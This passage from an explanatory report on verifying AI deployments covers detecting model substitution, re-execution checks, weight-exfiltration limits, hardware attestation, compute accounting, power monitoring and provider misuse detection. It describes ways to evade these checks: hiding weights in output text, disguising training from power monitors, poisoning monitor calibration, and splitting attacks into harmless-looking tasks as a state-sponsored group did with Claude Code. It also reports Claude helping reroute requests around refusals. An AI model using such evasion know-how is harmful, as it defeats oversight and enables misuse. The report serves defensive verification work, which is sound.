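$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a provider substitutes another model for 10% of its answers, 44 random checks have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. For the same chance, an inspector needs 459 checks if the provider substitutes 1% of answers, and about 4,600 if it substitutes 0.1%. The total number of answers makes almost no difference, so 44 checks work about as well for a service that gives a billion answers as for one that gives a thousand.

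However, an audit can include substituted answers without recognising them. In each of the 200-request audits above, about 20 answers came from the substitute, and the chance of a sample without any was less than one in a billion, but the audits caught anywhere from none to all of the substitutions. On short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, honest settings alone could make seven answers look odd, so API-TAIL raised an alarm only at eight. When the substitute was the previous release, most audits found fewer than eight odd answers among the 20 or so substituted ones.

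If an inspector recognises a substituted answer with probability *d*, *p* in the formula becomes *p* × *d*. An inspector who recognises one in ten substituted answers needs 459 checks instead of 44, even if no honest answer causes a false alarm.

The formula also assumes that the host can't tell the checks from ordinary requests. If the host serves the approved model whenever it suspects a test, the checked answers may include no substitutes, however common they are in ordinary traffic. Both tests therefore use prompts like those of real users, many taken from a public collection of conversations. Zhu and colleagues did not try their test against a host that knew exactly how it worked.

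### Running the request again

Along with the text, some services return the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens it chose, which a tester can compare with those of the reference model. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software method available to ordinary customers, since even compressing the model changes the probabilities. But they found that the probabilities also vary between chips and software versions, and that many hosts disclose few or none of them. In March 2025, Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock disclosed none.

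With re-execution, the verifier goes further and runs a claimed request again on trusted equipment to check whether the same answer comes out. This is difficult because computers round after every arithmetic step, so the order of the steps can affect the result. For example, if a computer that keeps three digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

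The order in which a machine adds numbers affects how the results are rounded, and that order varies with the type of chip, the software and the number of other requests the machine is handling. In some models, other people's requests even affect which parts of the model process a token. The differences are usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, rounding can decide which one is chosen, and everything after that point may differ. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Qwen3-235B received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though the software was set to always choose the most likely token.

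The verifier can avoid this problem by feeding the prompt and the host's finished answer into its own copy of the model instead of generating a new answer. In a single pass, the copy calculates what it would have predicted at each position given the host's text up to that point, so one early difference doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. A single pass is also faster than generation because the chip can process all the tokens in parallel. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, report that it is typically 3 to 10 times as fast.

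That leaves the random draw. It uses pseudorandom numbers, like the initial weights that Depue reproduced, so the verifier can repeat the draw if the host shares the starting value, called the seed. Many serving programs make the draw by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the token with the highest total. Karvonen and colleagues use this in Token-DiFR (short for "divergence from reference"), which gives each token in the host's answer the following score:

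$$\delta = \max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_c + T g_c)$$

Here *ℓ* is the score that the verifier's copy gives a token, *T* is the temperature, *g* is the noise that the seed produces for that token, and *c* is the token that the host returned. The first term is the highest total of any token, so *δ* is zero if the host returned that token. Suppose "river" has the highest total, 14.20, and "stream" has 14.18. If the host returned "stream", *δ* is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. If it returned "bank", with a total of 9.70, *δ* is 4.50, which needs another explanation. The verifier caps very large values of *δ* and averages *δ* over many tokens.

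When the host was honest, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Token-DiFR distinguished 4-bit compression from honest service within 300 tokens, a few paragraphs of text, with an AUROC above 0.999. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Karvonen and colleagues measured it only where the false-positive rate was below 1%, the range an inspector would need. Subtler changes took more text to detect, typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens when the model's working memory was compressed to 8 bits.

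The shared seed makes a large difference. A simpler test without one, which measures how probable the host's tokens are on average, needed roughly 5 to 10 times as much text to detect compression. It did little better than guessing when a simulated host adjusted its settings to hide the change, while Token-DiFR still worked.

Karvonen and colleagues also describe a more sensitive version, Activation-DiFR, in which the host sends a short summary of the model's internal calculations along with each answer. It caught 4-bit compression within two tokens and doesn't need the seed. But the summary shows only that the right model processed the text, not that it wrote it. This would concern a regulator, because a host could pass the check with harmful text from another source. A customer worried about cheap substitutes may not mind, because the host still had to run the full model to produce the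 summary. Using the two versions together covers both substitute models and text from other sources.

To do all this, the verifier needs the weights, the seed, the complete input and the host's sampling code. With an open-weight model, anyone with enough computing power can do it if the host cooperates. With a closed model, the developer can check its own service or another company's hosting of it, but an outsider would need access to a copy, probably in a secure facility. That access would also let an auditor test the model's behaviour using its internals. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts text for the large one to check.

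The verifier must also decide which differences to tolerate. For one of the three models in the study, Qwen3-30B-A3B, two honest serving programs differed from each other about as much as the 8-bit compression differed from normal service, so the main comparison excluded one of them. Even without that program, the basic score could not detect a temperature of 1.1 where the host had claimed 1.0 if answers from different types of chip were accepted as honest, though a verifier with the same chips and software as the host could detect it.

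Re-execution covers only the requests that the host has logged. Checking that the log is complete requires accounting for all the data centre's work.

### Catching weights on their way out

Re-execution may also help to stop the theft of model weights. A thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards and without declaring it. The weights of a large model might take up a terabyte, which is hard to send out of a data centre unnoticed. But a service sends out huge amounts of text every day, and an attacker who controls the server could hide the weights in it, piece by piece, through the choice of words.

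Rinberg and colleagues use the shared seed to limit how much hidden data such text can carry. A free choice among 131,072 tokens could convey 17 bits. If the seed and the model leave only two acceptable tokens, the choice conveys at most one bit, and if they leave one, it conveys none. Rounding leaves the choice open at only about 2% of positions. An attacker can hide data undetected only at those positions, or in other deviations small enough for the check to accept.

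In tests with Qwen3-30B-A3B, this limited the hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the traffic could otherwise have carried, so stealing a model would take at least 200 times as long. For a one-terabyte model and a terabyte of traffic a day, theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one. With ten times the traffic, it would take only about 20 days. The paper is inconsistent about the false-positive rate, which is below 1% in its abstract but 0.01% in its main text. Over a million tokens, the first rate could mean up to 10,000 false alarms, and the second would mean about 100.

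The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- The attacker has no other way out, such as stealing a disk or signalling through the timing of replies.
- Nobody can alter the log of inputs, answers and seeds.
- The attacker hasn't also taken over the computer that does the checking.
- The attacker can't predict which answers the verifier will pick.

The assumption about the checking computer may be the hardest to satisfy, because an intruder who has taken over the servers is already deep inside the company's systems. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping the computer almost completely disconnected from the network, which is feasible because it doesn't have to answer customers quickly. Their method does not block theft. An attacker willing to be noticed can go faster, and the developer then has to react in time to stop the theft.

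### Proof from hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a chip that keeps data secret even from the owner of the machine and can prove which code it runs. The proof takes the form of an attestation, a statement that the hardware signs. For a model, it could work like this:

1. The body that approves the model records a hash of the weights and of the serving software. A hash is a short string that changes if anything in the file changes.
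2. When the host starts the service, the hardware calculates the hash of whatever the host has loaded into the sealed area.
3. The hardware signs the result with a secret key from the manufacturer.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the two hashes.

A matching hash is much stronger evidence than any statistical test, because even the lightest compression of the weights would change it. The verifier can check the hash without its own copy of the weights or a powerful computer, but it also has to know that the answers come from the sealed area. The encrypted connection therefore has to end inside that area. Otherwise, the host could show an attestation from one machine and answer from another.

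Nvidia has built this technology into its Hopper and Blackwell chips. In 2025, Cai and colleagues measured how much it slows a model down by running Llama 3 8B on a single H100. In the sealed mode, the chip produced 2.9% fewer tokens per second when handling 64 requests at a time and 15.4% fewer when handling one. The first token of an answer arrived at most about 10 ms later. These slowdowns are small, but the test covered one small model on one chip, and the largest models run across many chips that would all have to be sealed and connected securely.

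Attestation moves trust from the host to the hardware manufacturer, as Cai and colleagues note. Somebody must also inspect the serving software, because a hash can show that the code is unchanged but not that it was good to begin with. An American regulator might accept Nvidia's signature on an American company's servers, but China might not. Scher and Thiergart's doubts about protecting a chip's secret key from a state also apply here. For now, the bigger obstacle may be that attestation works only if the host offers it.

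### Proof from mathematics

Cryptographic proofs don't require trusting the chip. In a zero-knowledge proof, the host publishes a commitment, a short tag that ties it to particular weights without revealing them. With each answer, the host supplies a proof that those weights produced it from the given input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or running the model. They still have to trust the mathematics and the program that implements it, and they need to know that the commitment is to the approved model.

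Full proofs are very slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite two systems from 2024 and 2025. One took about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion weights. The other took 803 seconds for each pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At one pass per token, a 2,000-token answer would need more than 18 days of proving. By comparison, the 8-billion-weight model in Cai and colleagues' test generated about 100 tokens per second inside its sealed area. Full proofs might be practical for a few very important answers from a small model, but not for a public service.

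Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, try to reduce the computation that proofs require by checking only some of the model's layers. The host commits to the model's internal calculations for each answer. The verifier then chooses which layers to check, concentrating on those that affect the output most, and the host must open the commitment at those layers. By the researchers' own measurements on LLaMA2, this adds 0.97% to the host's running time, and the verifier's work amounts to 0.12% of that time and needs no AI chip.

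This saving makes the detection of wrong calculations statistical, as in re-execution. Cryptography guarantees that the host can't change the calculations after committing to them, but whether the verifier notices a wrong one depends on which points it chooses to check. Baser and colleagues state that the checks do not establish where the committed values came from. The method also needs a trusted party to set it up.

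### The right model with the wrong instructions

Proof that a deployment uses the approved weights doesn't show that the deployment is acceptable, because an operator can do harm without changing them. One line in the system prompt can make a shopping assistant invent shortages, and an agent becomes more dangerous when someone connects it to a bank account or a laboratory's ordering system.

Tests on answers can sometimes detect added instructions, because the reference model doesn't have them. API-TAIL flagged a host that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. But a substituted model would raise the same alarm, so the tester can't tell which caused it. The test also covers only the service the tester can reach, and one host may serve thousands of operators, each with a different prompt.

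Re-execution is more informative because it needs the whole input. If a host leaves an instruction out of its log, the re-run answers should no longer match the originals. Even when the log is complete and the answers match, someone still has to read the prompt and decide whether it breaks a rule. Attestation can cover a system prompt if the approved software contains a fixed one, but most operators write their own.

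| Method | Access needed | Cost | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on answers | An ordinary account and a copy of the claimed model | For API-TAIL, under $0.16 in fees and 2–8 minutes on an AI chip per audit | Other companies' models, many close relatives, some hidden prompts | Some previous releases, light compression, rare substitution, other operators' prompts and tools |
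| Comparing probabilities | The same, plus token probabilities from the host | Running the reference model on each test | Compression and small version changes, if the settings are known | Hosts that withhold the numbers or behave differently when tested; harmful tools |
| Re-execution with a shared seed | Weights, complete input, seed and sampling code | One fast pass for each checked answer | 4-bit compression within 300 tokens, many wrong settings, most data hidden in answers | Requests missing from the log; harmful instructions and tools that the host has declared |
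| Trusted execution environment | Suitable chips, a cooperating host and approved hashes | 3–15% of output speed in one small test | Any change to the attested weights or code | Work on other machines, broken hardware security, instructions and tools outside the attested code |
| Full cryptographic proof | A cooperating host and a commitment to the approved weights | From 13 to 44 minutes per token in the two systems above | Any departure from the committed model's calculation | Harmful instructions in the input, and whatever tools do with the output |
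| TensorCommitments | A cooperating host and a trusted setup | About 1% more time for the host | Tampering at the points the verifier checks | Some tampering elsewhere, the origin of the values, harmful instructions and tools |

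## Accounting for the work done in a data centre

Re-execution can confirm that the requests in a host's log ran on the approved model, but the host could run a second service on the same chips and keep it out of the log. To rule this out, a verifier has to account for everything the site's chips did. Researchers call this compute accounting.

### Adding up the chip-hours

The unit of account is the chip-hour, one chip running for one hour. The work has five steps:

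1. Inspectors count the chips and make sure that none arrive or leave unnoticed. The number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period gives the site's capacity.
2. The prover records every job, including the chips it used, how long it took, and its model, code and data. The prover also gives the verifier a hash of each record at the time, so that nobody can rewrite it later.
3. The verifier picks some of the records at random, and a trusted cluster runs those jobs again.
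4. Equipment that the prover does not control measures how much the chips did in total.
5. The verifier compares the total with the confirmed jobs and asks whether the unexplained part is large enough for a violation.

The verifier uses the measured total to catch jobs that have no record. Re-running the recorded jobs also shows whether the prover has exaggerated how much computing time they took. Suppose the prover declares 100 chip-hours for a job that takes only 60 on the trusted cluster. The job is real and its results match, but 40 chip-hours are unexplained. This may be innocent, because chips often sit waiting for data, so the verifier needs to know how efficiently a given job should run on a given cluster. Baker and colleagues list working this out among the field's open problems.

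The trusted cluster creates its own problem, because the prover fears that it will leak weights and customers' data, and the verifier fears that the prover has rigged it. Scher and Thiergart call computing equipment that both sides trust "a tall order". *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design meant to reduce the trust required. Its secure environment repeats the same calculation, cross-checks the results, and releases only a statement in a format that both sides agreed on beforehand. Both sides also monitor the site physically. The only parts that both have to trust are analogue components simple enough to inspect. A companion piece, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, sets the standard that any evasion of such a system should be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter.

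Much of the record-keeping could start without new hardware. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company log all its computing in one database, recording the chip-hours, user, model and type of work for every job. The types are research, inference for customers, inference for the company's own staff, and monitoring. The log is meant to show whether a company has moved computing away from research that makes models more capable. In their example, the share of computing used for such research falls from 66% to 20%. They concede that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue, without measurements from a working system, that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat.

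A log like this can also include every chip-hour and still be misleading. For example, a company could label its own agents' work as customer service. An auditor would have to examine the jobs to notice.

For cloud companies, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes adding up the computing each customer received, using allocation logs, bills and usage data. It distinguishes the total computing a customer uses over a period from the capacity available to it at any moment. The November 2026 BIS rule on remote access sets its threshold by capacity, so a customer could stay below it and still do a great deal of computing over a year. The records come from the cloud company itself, and they show how much computing a customer used but not what it was used for.

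### What a 5% margin can hide

A site with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the accounting has a 5% margin of error, 360,000 chip-hours could go unexplained, as much as 500 chips provide in that month.

For a large training run, 360,000 chip-hours is very little, since a run on 100,000 chips would use that many in 3.6 hours. A verifier who wanted only to rule out such runs could accept the 5% margin, at least if the prover did not have many other sites with margins of their own.

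A deployment needs far less. If each chip generates 1,000 tokens per second, the 500 chips would produce about 1.3 trillion tokens in the month, enough for 10 million conversations a day at more than 4,000 tokens each. The actual rate depends heavily on the model, but even at a tenth of this speed the hidden service could handle a million such conversations a day.

Small operations are even harder to rule out. A disinformation campaign that published a million posts a day, each 100 tokens long, would generate 3 billion tokens in a month. At the assumed speed, this would take about 830 chip-hours, a little more than one chip can provide in a month. To rule it out by accounting alone, the verifier would need a margin of about 0.01%.

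The smallest possible margin depends on the measurements. Baker and colleagues describe three technical layers, each meant to verify compliance on its own: security features inside the chips, taps on the network, and sensors for physical signals such as power.

### Records made by the chip

The chip is in the best position to record what it does. With secure boot, a chip starts only software with an approved signature. That software could log each program the chip runs and where in memory it keeps the model and data, for confidential analysis later. Baker and colleagues expect this layer to offer the most transparency and eventually the smallest margin of error. In principle, the logs could be used to distinguish training from inference and one model from another.

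Some of the necessary features are already common, including the trusted execution environments in recent Nvidia chips. Older or insecure chips might need replacing. Two large gaps remain even with new chips. First, nobody has a proven method for determining from low-level records what a program does when its author has tried to disguise it. Second, the verifier has to know that the chip contains no backdoor, which means comparing a manufactured chip's physical layout with its published design.

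Ordinary chips already provide simpler measurements, such as how busy each part of the chip is. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that Rahman and Tajdari used these measurements to identify training with 98% accuracy across nine types of chip. Detection fell to 43% for one form of disguised training that was not in their classifier's training data. The prover also controls the hardware and software that produce the readings. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), the tamper-resistant monitoring that would make the readings trustworthy does not yet exist.

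### Taps on the network

A network tap copies data as it passes along a cable. Taps between chips would capture the numbers the chips exchange during a job, and a program could compare these with what the declared job should have produced. This could distinguish jobs in great detail, but only jobs that use several chips, because a small model that fits on one chip may send almost nothing to other chips.

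Taps could be fitted to existing chips, although Baker and colleagues think the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to each chip. One proposal, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a secure processor beside the chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips it may communicate with. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that one version could probably be ready to fit to existing chips after less than two years of design and testing. In December 2026, David (in Somerville) wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the technical tools for verification were still not ready to deploy. He describes himself as not an expert and used AI heavily in preparing his survey. He thinks a treaty to pause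 training would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down at first, until better tools allowed them to reopen.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes tapping the site's external connections instead. A gateway device would hash everything that enters or leaves and send the verifier only the hashes, while the prover would keep the original data. The verifier could later pick hashes at random and require the prover to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would rerun the requests without showing them to the verifier.

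The prover worries that the gateway might leak company secrets, so passive splitters in the optical fibre give the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. The verifier worries that the prover might hide messages in details that don't affect the content, such as the timing of data packets or spare fields in their headers. The gateway rewrites those details using random numbers that the two sides generate jointly, so that neither can choose them.

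This method works well against a hidden public service, because the service has to send its answers out of the building. The traffic would be too small to reveal the service. At four bytes per token, the 500 chips in the example would send out about 2 megabytes per second, roughly 1/6,000 of the capacity of a single 100-gigabit cable. But every recorded answer has to match a declared job, and if 5% of the records came from the hidden service, 90 random checks would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Checks at the gateway could therefore catch a deployment that falls within the margin of error of the chip-hour accounts.

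The method only stops the results of undeclared work from leaving the site through the monitored cables, not the work itself. An internal deployment, such as a group of agents doing research on the same cluster, might send out very little. The researchers also leave open how to deal with messages hidden in users' requests, which can contain almost any text. The method assumes that inspectors have found every cable, and the prover has to store all the data for as long as the agreement requires. The gateway exists only as a design, and its developers estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

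### Limits on bandwidth

A verifier could also try to prevent some kinds of work instead of recording them. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips. Chips within a group would have fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to everything outside. The verifier would need to inspect and monitor the equipment but would not have to see any code. The method needs only minor changes to existing technology.

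The limit works because training moves far more data than inference. If 128 chips each generate 1,000 tokens per second, together they produce about half a megabyte of text per second. Groups of chips training one large model together have to keep exchanging gradients, the numbers that determine how each weight should change. If the model has 100 billion weights and each gradient takes two bytes, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes. This would take more than four days over a connection that carries half a megabyte per second, and a large training run normally needs many thousands of exchanges.

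Developers are finding ways to train with less communication, which Scher and Thiergart consider one of the main difficulties for verification. A limit on communication that is strict enough today may therefore need tightening later. A group of 128 chips can also train a model by itself. This would be too slow for the largest models but could be enough to fine-tune an existing model and remove its safeguards.

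The limit offers almost no protection against a harmful deployment, because it is designed to allow inference. Four groups, or 512 chips, could run the entire hidden service in the example without exceeding the limit, and they wouldn't need to communicate with each other. The limit could slow the initial copying of the weights, but a host has to copy them only once per group, or not at all if they are already there for a declared service.

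### How much work a power meter can account for

Every calculation uses energy, so a power meter might be able to measure the total computation done in a data centre. Meters and other physical sensors, such as antennas, microphones and thermal cameras, can be added to existing data centres. They measure the chips from outside, so the prover cannot change the readings with software.

Energy use is hard to convert into work done, because the same amount of energy can power very different amounts of computation. Kimpson and colleagues found that one arithmetic operation on Nvidia A100 chips used between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a roughly 25-fold range. Most of the difference came from the number format, since calculations with shorter, less precise numbers need less energy. The values being multiplied also mattered. Within a 16-bit format, the energy per operation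 still ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

A verifier who sees only the meter must allow for honest work at the expensive end of the range. If the declared work was actually cheap, the prover can spend the difference on hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues express the largest amount that the meter cannot rule out as a share of the chip's capacity:

$$\beta(h) = \min\left[\,h\,\frac{r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}}}{r_{\text{hidden}}} + b,\;\; (1-h)\,\gamma\right]$$

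Here *h* is the share of capacity the declared work uses. The three *r* terms are the highest and lowest plausible energy for a declared operation and the lowest plausible energy for a hidden one. The term *b* allows for uncertainty about the chip's idle power, and *γ* is the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to the declared work's. The expression before the comma is the limit set by spare energy, and the one after it is the limit set by spare time on the chip.

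For declared work in a 16-bit format and hidden work in a faster 8-bit format, the measured values are about 2.14 for the fraction, 0.26 for *b* and 2 for *γ*. The worst case occurs when a chip spends 42% of its capacity on declared work. Both limits then equal 1.16, so the hidden work could exceed what the chip can do at full speed in the declared format.

The assumptions behind this worst case may never all hold at once. Even so, a schedule that the researchers constructed hid at least 41% of capacity, or about 4,100 chips at the 10,000-chip site. The limit falls to 5.9%, or 590 chips, when the verifier can, among other things, re-execute the declared work under known operating conditions and measure its energy use. This is still slightly more than the 5% margin in the example allows.

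The calculation also assumes a perfect meter and independent proof that the declared work took place. The measurements came from the chips' own energy counters, which the researchers treated as trusted laboratory instruments. A verifier would need external meters. The figures could also differ on newer chips. Still, the study makes a strong case that power readings are useful mainly alongside re-execution.

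### Whether power can tell training from inference

Power readings may be better for identifying the type of work than for measuring the amount. Training repeats a cycle of calculations that ends with an update to the weights. Inference first processes the prompt, at a speed limited by the chip's arithmetic, and then generates tokens, at a speed limited by memory. These activities produce different patterns in a chip's electrical current.

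According to Kimpson, Gargiulo and Kulp trained a classifier on recordings of electrical current that separated training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for families of models it had not seen. As with Rahman and Tajdari's on-chip readings, some disguises worked better than others. Against one kind, detection fell to between 48% and 88%, but an additional test for each weight update raised it to at least 98%.

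Classifiers can also fail on another laboratory's recordings. Kimpson tested two that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also classified every recording of prompt reading as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but completely missed one of those three runs. These results suggest that a verifier could not simply train a classifier on its own chips and rely on it elsewhere. They are not a fair measure of how good the classifiers are, because the two laboratories' sensors and processing differed.

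Kimpson therefore tested a different approach, which he calls a signature check. The verifier records the current drawn by the prover's chip during each kind of declared work, then raises an alarm if the current stops resembling those recordings, so the monitor needs no examples of training. Kimpson clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of training, inference, idling and non-AI work, including five ways of disguising training. The monitor checked the current in five-second windows and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows did not match the recordings of declared work.

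It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained disguised training. On a separate test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically after 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

These results depended on the recordings used to set up the monitor. It learns what is normal from one set, and a second set determines how unusual the current must be to trigger an alarm. The table shows what happened when Kimpson left declared work out of one or both sets.

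| Recordings of declared work | Hidden training | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Caught all 188 episodes | One in 8.8 hours |
| Only token generation in both sets | Alarm already on when 164 of the 188 episodes began | Almost constant while the chip was idle |
| Only token generation in the learning set, but idling also in the threshold set | Missed all 188 episodes | None |

A silent failure is more dangerous than a constant alarm, because a constant alarm at least lets the verifier notice that something is wrong. The silent monitor classified idling as so unusual that its threshold was set too high to detect training. The verifier could expose this fault by running some known training and checking for an alarm.

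A dishonest prover might also train during the threshold recordings. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of recordings was enough to hide the disguised run that most resembled declared work. The monitor still caught more than 99% of ordinary training, so checking it against ordinary training would not have revealed the problem. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings, spread them over several days and test the monitor with work that closely resembles what a cheater might run.

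False alarms could become a serious burden at a larger scale. One alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip would mean about 27,000 a day on 10,000 chips. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single alarm, and nearly all of the 8.8 hours were idle time. None occurred during the test's declared token generation, but that lasted less than half an hour, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 6.3 false alarms per hour. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an investigation but does not prove a violation.

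The experiment was also small. It used a model with 168 million weights on one chip, and the disguises did not adapt to the monitor. An operator serving many models to changing numbers of users would have to declare far more kinds of work, and Kimpson did not test the method under those conditions.

A single power meter for the whole site would remove the need for a sensor on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham explore this in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Their method looks for the regular rhythm of a large training job in the site's total power and tracks it as it drifts. In simulated data, it detected training hidden within declared inference. The simulation combined one dominant job with smaller training and fine-tuning jobs in the background. The method has not yet been shown to work on power readings from a real data centre.

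The hidden AI work in all these experiments was training. To find an undeclared deployment, the verifier would have to distinguish one kind of inference from another. This may be possible, because Kimpson's monitor flagged every window of prompt reading when its recordings did not include that stage. It might similarly flag a second model with an unfamiliar pattern, but Kimpson did not test this. If the declared model itself answers harmful requests, the chip performs the same kinds of calculation as for harmless ones, so the accounting would show no discrepancy and the verifier would have to look for evidence in the conversations.

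## Monitoring use for cyberattacks, weapons work and unauthorised agent actions

The provider (the company that serves the model, either its developer or a host such as AWS) is best placed to look for evidence in conversations.

### What a provider can see

The provider's fullest record of how a model is used is the conversation, including the operator's system prompt, the user's messages and files, and the model's answers. The provider also knows when a customer opened an account, who pays for it and which internet addresses the customer connects from.

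These details can be suspicious even when the text looks harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an account with a randomly generated email address. It logged in through the same proxies (relay computers that hide a user's location) as a group of banned accounts.

Comparing accounts can expose an operation that no single account would reveal. According to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026), OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to one campaign to "distil" ChatGPT's model, which means using its answers to train another. Viewed alone, each account might have looked like it belonged to a heavy user.

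Agents leave more evidence than chatbots. An agent's software often runs on the user's machine, but it has to send the result of each step to the model to get the next command. The provider may therefore see the commands and the responses from a victim's network.

AI developers mostly can't see what users do away from the model. Anthropic learned that a group in northern Yemen had test-fired a guided rocket because the group returned to Claude within hours to work out why the test had apparently failed. If the test had succeeded, Anthropic might never have known about it.

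Providers also know less about their customers than the account details suggest. The account with the random email address turned out to be a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Such arrangements are common. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* cites an estimate by the newspaper *Vedomosti*, based on Anthropic's stock-market filing. By this estimate, 5–7% of the company's revenue from January to September 2026, or $1.66–2.33 billion, came from people who resold Claude without permission or used it in unsupported countries. Most of them were probably not planning attacks, but Anthropic did not know who they were. Anthropic says that finding and blocking such accounts takes time, and that it continues to receive their payments until they are blocked.

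### From an alarm to a ban

Monitoring usually starts with a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories such as "weapons biology" and "harmless". It can check the prompt before the main model answers and check the answer as the main model writes it, so it can block an exchange immediately. A probe does a similar job using the main model's internal activity.

The first check has to be cheap because it runs on all traffic. The provider can then run a more expensive check, such as a larger model, only on what the first one flags. If the two checks cost *c*₁ and *c*₂ per request and the first flags a share *q* of requests, the average cost per request is

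$$c_1 + q\,c_2.$$

Suppose the first check uses 1% as much compute as answering the request, the second uses as much as the answer itself, and the first flags 2% of requests. Together they add 3% to the service's compute, whereas running the second check on every request would double it. People then review the alarms that remain after the second check. The disadvantage is that harmful requests the first check misses never reach the second.

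A case from May 2026 shows the later stages. Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make the chikungunya virus, which can cause weeks of severe pain, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Such research can help develop vaccines but can also produce a more dangerous virus.

Anthropic reviewed the case even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange. Its initial review found that the work was planned for a military research institute, although the researchers appeared to be civilians. Anthropic mentions no second automatic check between the classifier and this review.

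The company investigated further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform disguised its location and used a service with zero data retention, so nobody kept the prompts and answers. Its developers did their own programming through other accounts without this protection, which is probably why Anthropic could learn so much about them.

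Anthropic's usage policy allows it to warn users, limit their access, suspend them or ban them, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude is cracking down on abusive users*. In this case, it banned every associated account, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed the authorities and other affected AI companies. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company also identifies the people responsible where the evidence allows and uses the findings to improve the safeguards.

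The platform's operator regained access within days of the ban. Its customers continued to reach Claude through services with zero data retention, and its developers rerouted biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the developers had presented as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. Anthropic later found that Claude had also given editorial help with the chikungunya research. The information that Anthropic passed on may have been more valuable than the ban.

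### What the filters catch and miss

Calculating a classifier's detection rate requires knowing how many harmful cases it missed. A developer can count misses in a test made up of known attacks, but can't calculate the rate for real traffic from a list of detected cases, because nobody knows how much misuse went unnoticed.

In one case, an Iranian user was developing malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten of the user's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the user divided the work into small, harmless-looking programming tasks. The nine-in-ten figure is Anthropic's own count of Claude's refusals to one user, and it doesn't measure how often Claude refuses legitimate requests.

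| Case in Anthropic's 2026 report | What the safeguards stopped | What got through |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya research | All requests about the grant application | Later editorial help with the research |
| Bird flu research | Work on Anthropic's stronger models | Several weeks of help from two of its weakest models |
| Research on relatives of smallpox | Nothing | A complete grant application, drafted in about an hour |
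| Guided weapons in Yemen | Many requests | Help with guidance software |
| Iranian malware | Nine in ten openly malicious requests | Malware and phishing pages built in small steps |

Splitting up the work makes detection harder because each piece is weak evidence. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and an attacker is twice as likely as anyone else to ask for a certain kind of network tool. One such request raises the chance that the account belongs to an attacker to only about 1 in 50,000. If the provider sees 17 independent signs of the same strength from one account, their likelihood ratios multiply to 2¹⁷, or about 131,000, and the chance rises to 57%.

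The provider can make this calculation only if it keeps the requests and knows that they come from the same person. If the attacker spreads them over 17 unlinked accounts, the chance for each account stays at about 1 in 50,000. The calculation also overstates the evidence by treating the requests as independent. A security tester hired by a bank might make all 17 too, so after the first few, the rest do little to distinguish criminals from professionals.

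### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known detection of an attack divided in this way. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that broke attacks into small technical tasks. Members of the group told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

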